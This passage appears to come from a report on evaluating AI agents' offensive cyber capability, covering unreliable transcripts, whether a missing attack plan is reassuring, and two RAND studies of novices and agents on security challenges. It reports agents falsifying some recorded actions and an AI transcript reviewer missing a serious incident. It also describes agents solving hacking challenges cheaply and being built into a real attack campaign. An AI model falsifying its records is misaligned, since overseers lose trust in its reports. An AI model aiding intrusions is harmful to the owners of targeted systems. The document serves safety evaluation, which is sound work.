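The records may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of their recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to recognise, but they could have missed subtler ones. The transcripts were so long that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, and they sometimes noticed its errors only much later. Its readings also tended to reflect the agent's point of view.

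Even a search for serious misconduct can miss a case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but overlooked a set of runs with internet access that contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Evaluators should therefore also check by hand a sample of the runs in which an AI reader finds nothing wrong.

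### Is a missing plan reassuring?

Suppose an evaluator rules out all these other causes and concludes that an agent fails at a dangerous task only because it lacks a plan. There are two opposing views of what this implies.

On one view, the finding offers little reassurance, because a person, a scaffold or the next model can supply the plan. In several scenarios on OpenAI's cyber ranges, models succeeded without a plan about three months after they had succeeded with one. Attackers also don't have to wait for a better model. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* describes a real campaign in which the attackers built a semi-autonomous agent around Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

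The opposing view is that an agent's need for expert help still limits who can use it to cause harm. OpenAI relied on a version of this argument when gpt-5-thinking-mini needed substantial help on its ranges. An expert may be able to write the missing plan in an hour, but a novice can't, and there are far more novices than experts. Experts could also carry out many of these attacks without the agent, so it adds less to what they can do.

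Some evidence supports this second view. In a competition run by the training company Hack The Box, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that experienced teams with AI gained a lot, while less skilled ones did worse. If teams chose whether to use AI, differences between the teams could explain some of this.

A test of 2025 models by Irregular and the security company Wiz supports both views. In one case that SC Media describes, an agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding the weakness. A human analyst then found a way in and gained full access within about five minutes. The researchers concluded that human direction combined with AI execution worked best. The agent evidently lacked direction, which a person could supply quickly, although that person was a professional.

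The two views disagree mainly about the people who might use the agent. A missing plan hardly hinders a capable criminal group, but it may stop someone with no expertise, as long as no available model or scaffold can provide the plan.

A failure caused by a refusal or a formatting error is even less reassuring than one caused by a missing plan, because a little more training or a change to the scaffold can remove the cause. A refusal can still work as a safeguard if users can't alter the model.

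The second view also depends on how long agents will keep needing help. The International AI Safety Report 2026 described agents that lost track of their progress and could not recover from simple errors without human help, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Within months, several models had completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones on their own.

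### RAND's two studies

RAND has given the same security challenges to people using chatbots and to AI agents. The first study, the randomised trial that AISI commissioned, ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Participants with AI access used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest series of challenges, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for participants with a technical background. Most of the trial's estimates of AI's benefit were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder series with or without AI.

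The benefit for novices was largest on the first questions. RAND suggests that AI helped more by giving them basic skills and the motivation to continue than by assisting with every step. The trial also had spurious failures caused by refusals. The models refused requests from half of the participants with AI access, and 40% of those participants had to ask at least three more times, so the results may understate what the models could have contributed.

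These results favour the view that expertise limits who can cause harm. The models could provide a great deal of security knowledge, but most people could not turn it into a complete attack in the eight hours available.

The second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved every challenge, each in less than an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts were simple and contained no real knowledge of hacking. People intervened only a little, to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

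The second study did not test novices, despite its title. RAND infers from the simple prompts that a novice could have obtained the same results. That is plausible, but a novice might not manage to install the software or notice that a process has stalled. The comparison with the trial is also weak, because RAND changed the models, the software and the people at the same time. The comparison can't show whether the trial's participants lacked a plan or the skill to execute one, because the agents supplied both.

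One model also used progress that a different model had left on a target system. RAND presents this as a separate risk, because attackers' agents could exploit systems that someone else has already broken into. At least one run therefore started from a partly solved state, so its recorded time and cost may be too low.

Even with these problems, the study is strong evidence against relying on the need for expert help as a safeguard. The trial used models from August 2025 or earlier, and the retest reflects what was available in April 2026. In about eight months, challenges that neither novices nor technical participants had solved became solvable with prompts that contained no expert plan, so a policy based on the trial alone would soon have been out of date.

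The result applies to undefended systems with known kinds of weakness. Sperisen and colleagues think capture-the-flag tasks are becoming too easy and recommend tests with active defenders, who can notice an attack and respond. Expertise may matter more in those tests, because the attacker has to change plans when a defender does something unexpected. To measure how much AI helps novices, an evaluator could randomly assign them an agent, a chatbot or no AI, and give each novice a fresh copy of the target.
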